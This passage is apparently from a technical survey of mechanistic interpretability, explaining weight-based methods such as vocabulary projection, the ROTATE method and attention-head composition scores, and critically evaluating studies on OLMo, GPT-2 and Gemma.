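All the results so far come from weights. To see whether the classes match what neurons do, Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron of each class in OLMo-7B. They listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to each neuron's weight vectors, then looked for its strongest activations in 20 million tokens of the model's training data.

The enrichment neuron behaves as its weights suggest. All three of its vectors are close to "review", and its highest activation, 13.75, comes at the line break after the description of an e-book, where the next word is "Reviews". The conditional depletion neuron shows that a neuron with a negative cosine can raise the probability of a word. Its gate vector detects words like "today" and "nowadays", and its linear read vector detects the absence of "these". When both are present, the neuron reduces the absence and so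 promotes "these", which makes sense before the phrase "these days".

The depletion neuron is the most instructive because its weights alone would have misled us. Its activation is often positive, even though its gate and linear read vectors have a cosine of −0.72. With that cosine, we would expect their dot products with the stream to have opposite signs, making the activation negative. The positive activations typically occur at punctuation where the next word is "Meanwhile" or "instead". There the neuron seems to suppress "again", a similar word that would be wrong. On the token "once", where "again" would be a plausible continuation, the gate's dot product is slightly negative. Swish then gives a negative number, and the neuron strengthens "again".

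These checks show when six neurons are active, but Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations, so we don't know how the output would change without them. All six neurons also come from the last four layers and had unusually clear output vectors, whereas the largest group of interest, the conditional enrichment neurons, is concentrated much earlier. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a few of those more briefly. One neuron in layer 4, for example, activates on "Egypt" and has "Egypt" among the closest tokens to all three of its vectors. They propose that such neurons carry out an early step of factual recall, in which the model adds related facts to the representation of a name. This hypothesis is reasonable, because the neurons have suitable weights and sit in the layers where other researchers have located that step, but it hasn't been tested.

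### One neuron's output and other neurons' inputs

Comparing one neuron's output weights with the input weights of a neuron in a later layer can tell us about communication between them, but the number of pairs makes this difficult. GPT-2 small has 66 combinations of an earlier and a later layer, each with 3,072 × 3,072 pairs of neurons, for a total of more than 600 million pairs.

Kearney (2023) made this comparison for GPT-2 Medium and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in his MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*. He first checked that neuron vectors are sensible directions to compare. For a set of grammatical and positional properties, such as whether a token is a past-tense verb or has occurred before, he tested how well a single direction in GPT-2's stream could separate tokens with the property from tokens without it.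 After the attention heads of layer 5, the best read vector identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy and the best write vector with 87%. The best direction from each of the other sets, including the stream's own coordinates, got 62%, where guessing would get 50%. Some of this advantage could come from having four times as many neurons as coordinates to choose from, but the gap is large, and he measured accuracy on tokens that he had not used for the selection.

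Kearney then computed the cosine of every write vector with every read vector in the network, including pairs where the reader comes first and no communication is possible. For each write vector he kept the highest cosine in each layer. His plots leave out write vectors that don't reach 0.4 with any read vector. That number only keeps the plots readable, and he offers no evidence that neurons start to communicate at 0.4. (The highest of thousands of cosines will also be well above zero by chance.)

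Kearney expected each layer's write vectors to align best with the read vectors of the next few layers, but most layers aligned best with themselves. This can't be communication, because a layer reads its input before it writes its output. Many of the matches came from individual neurons whose own read and write vectors lie along the same line. Kearney called those with opposite vectors "erase" neurons and those with matching vectors "preserve" neurons. They correspond to depletion and enrichment in models without a gate. His explanation for the erase neurons resembles the 2021 remark about memory management. He suggests that the preserve neurons protect a feature from the noise that other neurons add when they write in overlapping directions.

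To test this, he sampled a few neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2, the layer that seemed to have the most of both types, and ran the model on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. Adding an erase neuron's output made the values along its read direction less spread out and moved them closer to zero. The MLP's output along this direction was only weakly correlated with its input, but the correlation was much higher when the neuron was removed. Preserve neurons instead spread the values out, and removing one made the correlation between input and output disappear or turn negative.

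This result follows partly from arithmetic, since an active neuron with opposed input and output vectors reduces what it reads. The experiment also showed that the neurons are active on ordinary text, and that a single one can outweigh thousands of others in the same MLP. However, Kearney measured the effect only at the output of that MLP. The idea that later layers use the freed space, or need the preserved feature, is his interpretation. He made no such checks in GPT-J, so the erase and preserve neurons there are inferred only from weights.

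He also didn't test any of the aligned pairs in different layers. The best evidence on those is still the correlation of activations that Wang found in GPT-2 small.

For neurons that write to attention heads, though, Wang ran a causal test. He ranked all eligible neurons by how strongly their write vectors feed the queries, keys and values of GPT-2's five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced the model's induction gain (its benefit from repetition in the text) by 19.5%. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by 0.1% on average and at most 0.9%. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that matter for induction, but only in bulk, since removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%. Some of the damage may not be specific to induction, because predictions on ordinary text also got worse, by 0.11 nats (the unit of the model's training loss).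 Induction heads are also a hard case for the method, because four of the five rank in the bottom three of their layer for the strength of their connections from neurons.

### Vocabulary projection

When two neurons are aligned, we know that they share a direction but not what it means. The unembedding matrix helps because it reads from the residual stream using one vector per token, so each of its directions corresponds to a known token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream, so the dot products of a neuron's write vector with all the token vectors are virtual weights from the neuron to the logits. Interpretability researchers call this calculation vocabulary projection.

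Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 1, 0, 0) for "Ann", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "Bob" and (0, 0, 0, −1) for "Lee". The write vector (0, 2, 0, 1) has projections of 2, 0 and −1 on them. Ignoring the final normalisation, an activation of 3 directly adds 6 to the logit of "Ann", leaves "Bob" unchanged and subtracts 3 from "Lee". A gated neuron can also have a negative activation. At −3, it would lower "Ann" by 6 and raise "Lee" by 3, so one has to look at the tokens with the most negative projections as well as the most positive.

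Projecting a read vector is harder to justify, because no neuron reads from the unembedding matrix. The projection shows which tokens' output directions would activate the neuron if they were in the stream. This is informative only if the stream at that depth represents words in roughly those directions. That assumption is safer in late layers and in models such as Gemma 2, which use the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens.

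Most neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so the list of top tokens can be a jumble or show only one of them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate a neuron's concepts using only its weights. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a weight vector and looks for nearby directions with a very uneven projection onto the vocabulary, with large values for a few tokens and small values for the rest.

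Avrahamy and colleagues measure unevenness by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the projections, after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, minus 3. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. A vector that raises only one token in a hundred has a kurtosis of 95, and one that raises half of them has −2. They had reason to think that high kurtosis marks single concepts. Other researchers had already identified neurons that strongly promote one concept in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis is also close to zero in an untrained model and rises during training.

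For a weight vector w, ROTATE works as follows:

1. Start from a random reflection, which turns w into another vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection step by step to maximise λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + cos(v, w). The first term favours a few strong tokens, the second keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and hide the tokens that stood out in its projection so that the next search has to find something else.
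4. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has a coherent function for each sign of its activation. Its activation is 2.76 on program code with comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". Its write vector has a channel for "negative" and "positive", which the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Other channels have "until", "wasn't" and "wait" at their negative end, so the neuron promotes those words when its activation is negative.

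### Testing the channels

The channels are fairly stable. Four runs from different starting points on 50 neurons found matching channels with a mean cosine of 0.9. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as proof that ROTATE finds concepts that ordinary projection misses. It does, but randomly chosen tokens would have about the same median rank, so the neuron's own projection gives little reason to believe in these concepts, and evidence that they are real has to come from activations.

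Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the input side, they used the gate vectors. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activate it most, so the descriptions depend on data even though the channels don't. Another prompt produced 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't. The channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

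| Model and layer | ROTATE channels that pass | Best comparison method | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The comparison methods use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into separate features. A method that uses no activations beats them, which is impressive. But more than half of the channels in Gemma fail a test that the random baseline passes about a fifth of the time.

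A second test gave a language model five descriptions and a text that strongly activates the neuron. One description came from the channel that best matches the text, and the model chose it in 49% to 60% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. So the channels account for many of a neuron's strong activations, but far from all.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate vectors. Removing the channel that matched a text pushed the activation towards zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Part of this contrast follows from how they sorted the texts, which weakens the evidence. Removing a channel v of length 1 from a gate vector w lowers the gate's dot product with the stream x by (w · v)(v · x), and they had assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x.

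The output side has not been tested on running text. Avrahamy and colleagues multiplied the write vector by up to 400, substituted it for a token's embedding in a prompt that repeats words, and recorded which words the model produced. Removing a channel from the vector beforehand made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common, with wide variation. This confirms that the model can decode separate concepts from the vector, but not that the neuron promotes them in the layer where it writes and at its normal activations, which are far smaller.

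The channels are most useful for describing what a neuron does when it is moderately active. Avrahamy and colleagues merged the descriptions of each neuron's channels into a single description and compared it with descriptions based on the texts that activate the neuron most. For texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a language model chose the ROTATE description over the strongest activation-only description in 63% to 69% of comparisons. For the top 100 texts, a simpler method that combines activating texts with ordinary vocabulary projection did about as well as ROTATE.

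ROTATE can find only what can be expressed in vocabulary tokens. Some neurons regulate how confident the model is, and others track a token's position. Their weights may not project meaningfully onto any set of tokens, in which case a search for high kurtosis would miss them.

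## How strongly two attention heads connect: the composition score

A neuron has one write vector and one read vector, so a single cosine describes the connection between two neurons. An attention head in GPT-2 small reads and writes in up to 64 directions, with a different strength in each, so its connection to another head is a matrix. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces that matrix to one number between 0 and 1.

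### The formula

If head A comes before head B, there are three scores, one for each way that A can feed B:

| Composition | Score |
|---|---|
| Q | ‖QK_Bᵀ OV_A‖ / (‖QK_B‖ ‖OV_A‖) |
| K | ‖QK_B OV_A‖ / (‖QK_B‖ ‖OV_A‖) |
| V | ‖OV_B OV_A‖ / (‖OV_B‖ ‖OV_A‖) |

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each numerator is the size of the virtual weights between the two heads. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the size of each head's own weights, so the score, like a cosine, stays the same if A's output weights double.

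The K-composition score uses the whole QK matrix, even though A's message enters through the key, because Wang notes that a key has an effect only if some query matches it. If B's queries never match a certain key direction, the QK matrix gives that direction a strength near zero, while W_K alone would count it in full. A's message can also enter B's query and key at the same time, but this doesn't need a fourth score. Wang proves that the normalised size of this joint effect can't exceed either the Q or the K score, and in GPT-2 small it was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

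The Frobenius norm ‖M‖ reflects how much a matrix M stretches its inputs on average. If an input vector has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction of a d-dimensional space, multiplying it by M gives a vector whose squared length, the squared gain, averages ‖M‖²/d. For example, a matrix that triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged has a squared norm of 9 + 1 = 10, so its average squared gain is 5. The composition score thus compares the gain of the path through both heads with the gains of the two heads separately, for inputs spread evenly in all directions, unlike the inputs a head receives on real text.

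### Expanding the score into pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition shows what determines the score. It splits any matrix into a sum of steps. Each step takes the dot product of the input with a read direction, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result along a write direction. All directions have length 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, and the list of them is its spectrum. The matrix's squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared strengths.

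Suppose A writes in its direction number l with strength s_l, and B reads from its direction number k with strength t_k. If the angle between these directions is θ_kl, B picks up s_l cos θ_kl of what A wrote and multiplies it by t_k. Squaring and adding over all pairs of directions gives the squared numerator:

‖product‖² = sum over k and l of t_k² s_l² cos² θ_kl

In two dimensions, let A write along (1, 0) with strength 3 and along (0, 1) with strength 1. Let B read from (0.8, 0.6) with strength 2 and from (−0.6, 0.8) with strength 1.

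| A writes along | B reads from | Product of squared strengths | Squared cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 9 × 4 = 36 | 0.64 | 23.04 |
| (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The contributions add up to 28.36. The squared norms of the two matrices are 10 and 5, so the squared score is 28.36/50 = 0.57 and the score is 0.75. If B's stronger read direction were (1, 0), in line with A's stronger write direction, the score would be 0.86. If it were (0, 1), the score would be 0.51. Both heads use the whole two-dimensional space in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from how the strong directions line up.

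Dividing by the norms turns each squared strength into a share of the total. If p_k is B's share in direction k and q_l is A's share in direction l, the squared score is the sum of p_k q_l cos² θ_kl. Wang points out that this is a weighted average of squared cosines, since the weights p_k q_l add up to 1.

### Why equal matches get unequal scores

Suppose A writes in 64 directions with equal strength, and B reads from the same 64 directions, also with equal strength. Each direction's share is 1/64, and of the 4,096 pairs of directions, 64 have a squared cosine of 1 and the rest have 0. The squared score is 64 × 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/64, so the score is only 0.125, even though no two heads that each use 64 directions equally could match better.

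Matrices A and B score 1 if and only if both have rank one, meaning each has a single read direction and a single write direction, and A's write direction matches B's read direction. If those two directions are 78 degrees apart, the score is 0.2, which is still higher than the score for the perfect 64-dimensional match. Wang puts neuron pairs and head pairs on one scale because the score for two neurons is their absolute cosine. The scale runs from 0 to 1 for both, but the highest score a pair can reach depends on the spectra of its matrices.

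A score can also fall while the connection stays the same. A matching rank-one pair has a score of 1. If B also starts to read another head's output from a second, perpendicular direction with equal strength, the score drops to 0.71, even though the virtual weights from A to B haven't changed. A head that reads from many others therefore tends to have a low score with each of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues also discuss this dependence on the strengths of individual directions, and their own measure leaves the strengths out.

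### Other denominators

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a denominator that removes part of the problem. They sort each matrix's strengths from largest to smallest, multiply the largest by the largest, the second by the second and so on, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. This is the largest value the numerator could reach if we could rotate the heads freely. In the two-dimensional example, it is √(3² × 2² + 1² × 1²) = √37, compared with √50 for the original denominator.

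| B's stronger read direction | Original score | Turner and Strand's score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.86 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

With this denominator, the matching 64-dimensional heads also score 1, but the score for randomly oriented heads now depends on their spectra. In a 768-dimensional stream, the original score for such heads is typically about 0.036 whatever their spectra. The new score would be about 0.29 for heads with 64 equal strengths and 0.036 for heads with a single direction. So scores of 0.2 from two pairs of heads still can't be compared without looking at the spectra.

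*Cosine similarity for whole matrices* also gives full overlap a score of 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses it to compare which parts of the stream different heads read from, and which parts they write to. Wang considers a normalisation of this kind but rejects it, because two matrices that use every direction of the stream equally would get the top score without any selective alignment. That argument is convincing for matrices that fill the stream, but when two heads share the same 64 of 768 dimensions, their alignment is selective. The original score reflects this too, since 0.125 is well above the chance level of 0.036. It is reasonable for testing whether a pair is aligned more than chance would explain, but poor for ranking pairs with different spectra.

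### The two-layer model of 2021

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. They computed all three scores between first-layer and second-layer heads, then subtracted from each the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs showed no substantial composition. The exception was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads.

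This tidy picture was partly the result of a programming error. Multiplying 768 × 768 matrices is slow, so researchers rearrange the products to work with the smaller matrices that make up each head. Reversing the order of two matrices preserves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it does not generally preserve the Frobenius norm, as the software assumed. Suppose M reads from (1, 0) and writes along (0, 1), while N both reads from and writes along (0, 1). Applying M and then N gives a matrix of norm 1, but the reverse order gives zero because M doesn't read what N writes.

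The quantity that the software computed instead depended on whether the induction head's query uses the same information that the previous token head moves. This is true of an induction circuit in particular, so the error highlighted induction and filtered out other composition. In the corrected results that Elhage and colleagues later published, the K-composition with the previous token head is just as important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. (Wang's map avoids the error by rearranging the trace of MᵀM, which equals the squared norm of M. It takes 0.1 seconds to score every pair of heads in GPT-2 small.)

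The scores had also suggested that V-composition hardly mattered in this model. Elhage and colleagues tested that with an ablation that makes no use of the score:

1. Run the model and record all attention patterns. Keep these patterns fixed in the later runs.
2. Run it again without adding any head's output to the stream, but save the outputs.
3. Run it a third time, adding the saved outputs. Each of these has passed through only one head.

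Any remaining difference from the intact model comes from paths through two heads, and these paths had a small effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold in larger models, and it doesn't hold in every two-layer model either.

### Composition during training

The score depends only on weights, so researchers can compute it at every saved checkpoint of a training run and follow a circuit as it forms. For example, they can use attention patterns to see when a head begins to attend to the previous token, and K-composition to see when a later head begins to read that head's output.

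The two events need not happen at the same time. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer sequences. Previous token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the model also became better at using earlier context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes induction heads appearing abruptly at the same time as learning from context sharply improves.

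Wang tracked composition scores through the training of two larger models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B. At the start, only 2% to 3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Within the first thousand steps, 61% to 84% of the pairs had Q- and K-composition significantly above chance, and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number grew until the end of training.

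So heads align early, but it's unlikely that most pairs in a model form a useful circuit within a thousand training steps. Instead, many heads may start to use the same few strong directions of the residual stream. Following a particular circuit requires the score for a specific pair of heads and evidence of what those heads do.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows experimentally that the exact directions matter for training. The experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with a 64-dimensional stream and eight heads per layer. The model receives two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. It has to output the matching label, which changes at random between examples, so it must copy the label from earlier in the input.

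Singh and colleagues trained several such models from different random starting weights, and all of them developed previous token heads. They then froze a trained first layer and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a model with the same starting weights. All the trained first layers had previous token heads, so these heads probably wrote in different directions, and the second layer's starting weights suited only one of those directions.

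### The score and ablation disagree

Singh and colleagues also compared composition scores with ablations of their trained model. To test a path, they left only one head active in each layer and kept the second layer's values the same as in the intact model, so that only the attention pattern could change. The best path, from first-layer head 2 to second-layer head 3, reached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for choosing between the two labels at random. First-layer heads 1 and 5 also worked as previous token heads. Removing one head at a time had not revealed their importance, because the remaining heads could compensate.

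The composition scores picked out the most important connections, including K-composition from first-layer head 2, but Singh and colleagues found them "way noisier" than the ablations. One reason may be that their formula multiplies W_O by W_Q, W_K or W_V instead of using the merged QK and OV matrices, so it counts key directions that no query matches. Their model's residual stream is also narrow, which makes accidental alignment more common. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in 64 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in 768.

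V-composition was important in this model, unlike in the 2021 one. When Singh and colleagues removed all first-layer outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns intact, accuracy fell to 55%. Removing the three previous token heads in this way left accuracy at 99.85%, while removing the other five heads lowered it to 34%. The previous token heads mainly control where the second layer attends, and the other five mainly affect what it copies.

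*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reported the first clear failure of the composition score on a real language model, GPT-2 small. It tested connections that the IOI study had already established, such as the one from S-inhibition head 7.9 to name mover 9.9, and found that heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than randomly chosen heads. The paper also cites Singh and colleagues as evidence that the score is noisy in larger models, but their model was small and trained on an artificial task, so the evidence on GPT-2 small comes from *Talking Heads* itself.

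The expansion into pairs of directions suggests why. Suppose a message uses only one direction, which carries 2% of each head's squared strength. Even if the writer and reader match perfectly along it, this adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the squared score. Chance alignment already contributes about 0.0013, so the score rises from 0.036 to 0.041. This increase doesn't stand out among trained heads, whose scores vary a lot. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 55% of K-composition scores significantly above chance and 34% significantly below. Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal once they split the heads into single directions, which supports this explanation.

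### Better results on GPT-2 small

The score can still find some connections in GPT-2 small. Wang ranked all earlier heads by their K-composition with each of the model's five induction heads, and head 4.11 came first for all five. Head 4.11 is one of the previous token heads from the IOI study, so the ranking recovered a known connection without running the model.

This test is easier for two reasons. First, all scores in a ranking share the same reader, so only the writers' spectra can distort the comparison. Second, the message is probably spread over more directions, because a previous token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, while an S-inhibition head mostly passes on one of two positions. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues found one- or two-dimensional messages for their examples of Q- and V-composition, but not for K-composition.

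Wang then looked for larger structures by keeping only connections whose scores were exceptional among pairs of the same composition type and the same distance in layers. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections. A clustering algorithm sorted the connected heads into five groups. One group contained 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Replacing this group's outputs with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's induction gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

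That is a large effect, but Wang chose the group because it contained the five induction heads, which alone account for 60.8% of the gain. The composition scores contributed the choice of the other 25 heads. A stricter control would keep the five induction heads in every group and draw the other 25 at random.

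## Splitting heads into single directions

Whole-matrix composition scores didn't reliably pick out known connections in GPT-2 small, so Merullo and colleagues split the heads into single directions and scored each one separately.

### One component at a time

With read directions r, strengths s and write directions w, the singular value decomposition of a head's OV matrix is

OV = s₀ w₀ r₀ᵀ + s₁ w₁ r₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ w₆₃ r₆₃ᵀ

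Each term, or singular component, is a rank-one matrix and works like a neuron without a nonlinear function. A component of a QK matrix has a query direction q and a key direction k. It adds s (q · x_i)(k · x_j) to the attention score, so a strong match between x_i and q has no effect unless x_j also matches k.

One can put a single component of head A into the composition score in place of A's whole matrix. The component's strength then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is how well its write direction fits the directions that head B reads from. If c_l is this score for component l, and q_l is the component's share of A's total squared strength, then

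(whole-head score)² = sum over l of q_l c_l²

A weak component therefore counts for little, as in the earlier example of a perfect match along one direction with 2% of each head's squared strength. Splitting those heads has this effect:

| What one scores | Score |
|---|---|
| All of A with all of B | 0.041 |
| A's component with all of B | 0.14 |
| A's component with B's component | 1 |

Random directions typically score about 0.036 in every row, so the message is almost invisible in the first row and obvious in the last. But each pair of heads now has 4,096 pairs of components, and some will match fairly well by chance.

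### The inhibition and duplicate-token channels

Merullo and colleagues tried this on the IOI heads of GPT-2 small. They label a component by layer, head and rank, counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of S-inhibition head 8.6. Its score against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average of the 64 components in its head. For comparison, the largest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution is usually two or three standard deviations above the average. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component.

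V-composition gave a similar result. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 of duplicate token head 3.0 fed the S-inhibition heads far more strongly than the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

To test whether the model uses the inhibition channel, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value in the head's weights to zero, rebuilt the head from the remaining components and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. If 9.9 gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and "John" 10%, the score is 0.7.

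Removing the top-composing component of one head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%. Head 7.3 was the exception, with little effect on its own. These are modest reductions, but each comes from deleting one of 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work. A second experiment kept only one component in each of the four heads:

| Components kept in the S-inhibition heads | Average inhibition score |
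|---|---|
| All | 0.7 |
| The top-composing one in each head | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value in each head | 0.04 |

Four of the 256 components preserve a bit less than half of the effect, so the channel is important, but the other directions also contribute. The direction in which a head writes most strongly was nearly useless here (last row), so one can't find a head's message by looking at its largest singular value.

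### Switching the name

Since a component writes along a single line, an experimenter can replace the head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. Merullo and colleagues did this with component 8.10.1 on 200 IOI sentences, half of which mention the correct name first. Moving the point one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, regardless of which was correct. The replacement contained nothing that the original head had read from the sentence, so the line carries a position rather than a name, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found by patching.

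The two ends of the line along a singular vector have different meanings, and the decomposition doesn't determine which end is positive, because reversing both a component's read and write directions leaves its matrix unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore interprets the two ends of each singular vector as separate features.

Editing the duplicate-token channel also changed which name head 9.9 attended to less. The edit added a vector from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads. Random heads and unrelated components didn't have these effects.

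Changing where the model attends may not change its answer, so Merullo and colleagues also patched the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%. It's impressive that directions read off the weights come so close. However, patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The weight edits make this explanation less likely, because deleting a component only removes something the model was already writing.

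The channel also has a role outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, then the same list reordered with one object missing, which the model had to name. Moving activations along one inhibition component could direct 9.9 only to the first or last object. With three components, each object had its own region of the three-dimensional space, until the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Placing the activations in the right region raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. Because the experimenters chose the region using the position of the correct answer, the result shows that the channel can select an item, but only suggests that crowding in the channel causes the unedited model to fail on long lists.

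### Two limits of the method

Splitting the heads didn't help with K-composition. When Merullo and colleagues tested the connection from previous token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, no component stood out. Wang's ranking by whole-matrix score did recover this connection, so splitting seems to work for messages confined to a few directions, and the whole-matrix score for those spread over many.

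The method also needed a known starting point. Merullo and colleagues began with component 7.9.6, from a head that Wang and colleagues had already identified, and looked for heads that compose with it in either direction. Many of the other IOI heads stood out, much more clearly than with whole matrices. But the researchers compared the heads by eye, and they knew which ones they hoped to find. Someone studying an unfamiliar model would have to choose a starting component without this knowledge, then decide which of its many matches matter.

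### Head 8.3

Merullo and colleagues tried something closer to that situation when they searched all earlier heads for components that compose strongly with name mover 9.9. They found four unfamiliar ones: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 had the highest composition score, above every S-inhibition component, yet removing it lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. The reductions for the S-inhibition components were 7% to 14%, or roughly 0.05 to 0.10 if those percentages are relative to the average score of 0.7.

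The top result was therefore a false positive for someone looking for the IOI circuit. But the weights don't specify a task, so the connection could matter on other text. Merullo and colleagues took several steps to look for a function it might serve there.

They first checked whether 8.3 copies tokens as a name mover does, by projecting its output onto the vocabulary and comparing the top token with the one it attended to. The two always matched for 9.9 but never for 8.3. Forcing the output of 8.3 along the line of 8.3.0 changed 9.9's attention, but not according to the position of the names, so 8.3 doesn't behave like an S-inhibition head either.

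On web text, head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. Merullo and colleagues tested this with 84 pairs of sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the". The head put about 35% of its attention on the noun when it suited the verb, and about 5% when it didn't, as with "eating". This is good evidence that the head attends to relevant context.

The evidence that it passes this information to 9.9 is weaker. Merullo and colleagues took passages in which 8.3 was active and added 8.3.0's write direction, multiplied by −1,000, to the stream. On average, 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had selected rose from 9% to 12%, though the effect varied a lot between passages. They point out that 8.3 attends to the last token of a phrase like "the corridor", while a head that copies the phrase should start with "the", so their measure could miss some successes. But −1,000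 is ten times the largest value they used per direction in the list experiment, and adding so large a vector also alters the normalisation of the stream.

Head 8.3 therefore probably has a function other than inhibition, but it is unproven that component 8.3.0 serves that function by guiding 9.9. Removing 8.3.0 on the passages where 8.3 is active would test this better than adding a very long vector. The direct connection is real either way, since it follows from the weights and 9.9 responds when an experimenter forces a signal through it. The score couldn't predict whether the connection would carry anything relevant on IOI sentences.

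### Letting the text choose the directions

One way to avoid such cases is to let activations decide which components count. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the weights only to supply a list of candidate directions. Their method needs one run of the model on each prompt:

1. Find a head that gives more than half of its attention to a single source token.
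2. Split the attention score for that token into 64 contributions, one for each component of the QK matrix.
3. Treat as noise the largest group of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and keep the rest.
4. Take what each earlier head actually wrote at the two positions, and measure how much of it lies along the kept directions. Select the smallest set of heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total.
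5. Repeat from each selected head that also has a clear target for its attention.

Suppose a head had only six components, which contribute 12, 5, 3, 3, −2 and −4 to a score of 17. The last four add up to zero, so the method treats them as noise and continues the trace with the first two. On another text, the same head might use different components. The method therefore uses the activations twice, first to choose the directions and then to measure what earlier heads wrote along them.

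Franco and Crovella found that a head typically needs 20 or fewer of its 64 components to produce its score, and often only two or three. They call this sparse attention decomposition. It wasn't specific to IOI, since a sample of unrelated texts gave similar numbers. The number of components also made sense given what the heads do. Previous token head 4.11 mostly used a single component to decide where to attend, while duplicate token head 3.0, which has to compare whole tokens, used many. (The result for 4.11 doesn't conflict with its spread-out message to the induction head, which depends on its OV matrix.)

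Selecting the components makes a big difference to a trace. When Franco and Crovella used all 64, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name mover 9.9, and the known connections weren't evident. After the selection, the clearest contributors included S-inhibition heads 8.6, 7.3 and 7.9. They then traced backwards from the three name movers on 256 prompts. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace contained 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may belong in the circuit, since Wang and colleagues' version is incomplete.

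To check the connections, they subtracted a signal from the stream or added a second copy of it. Subtracting almost any of the signals made the model worse at IOI, and doubling them made it better. The cosine similarity between the edited and original streams was usually above 0.999, so large disruptions to the stream can't explain the effects.

### Later versions

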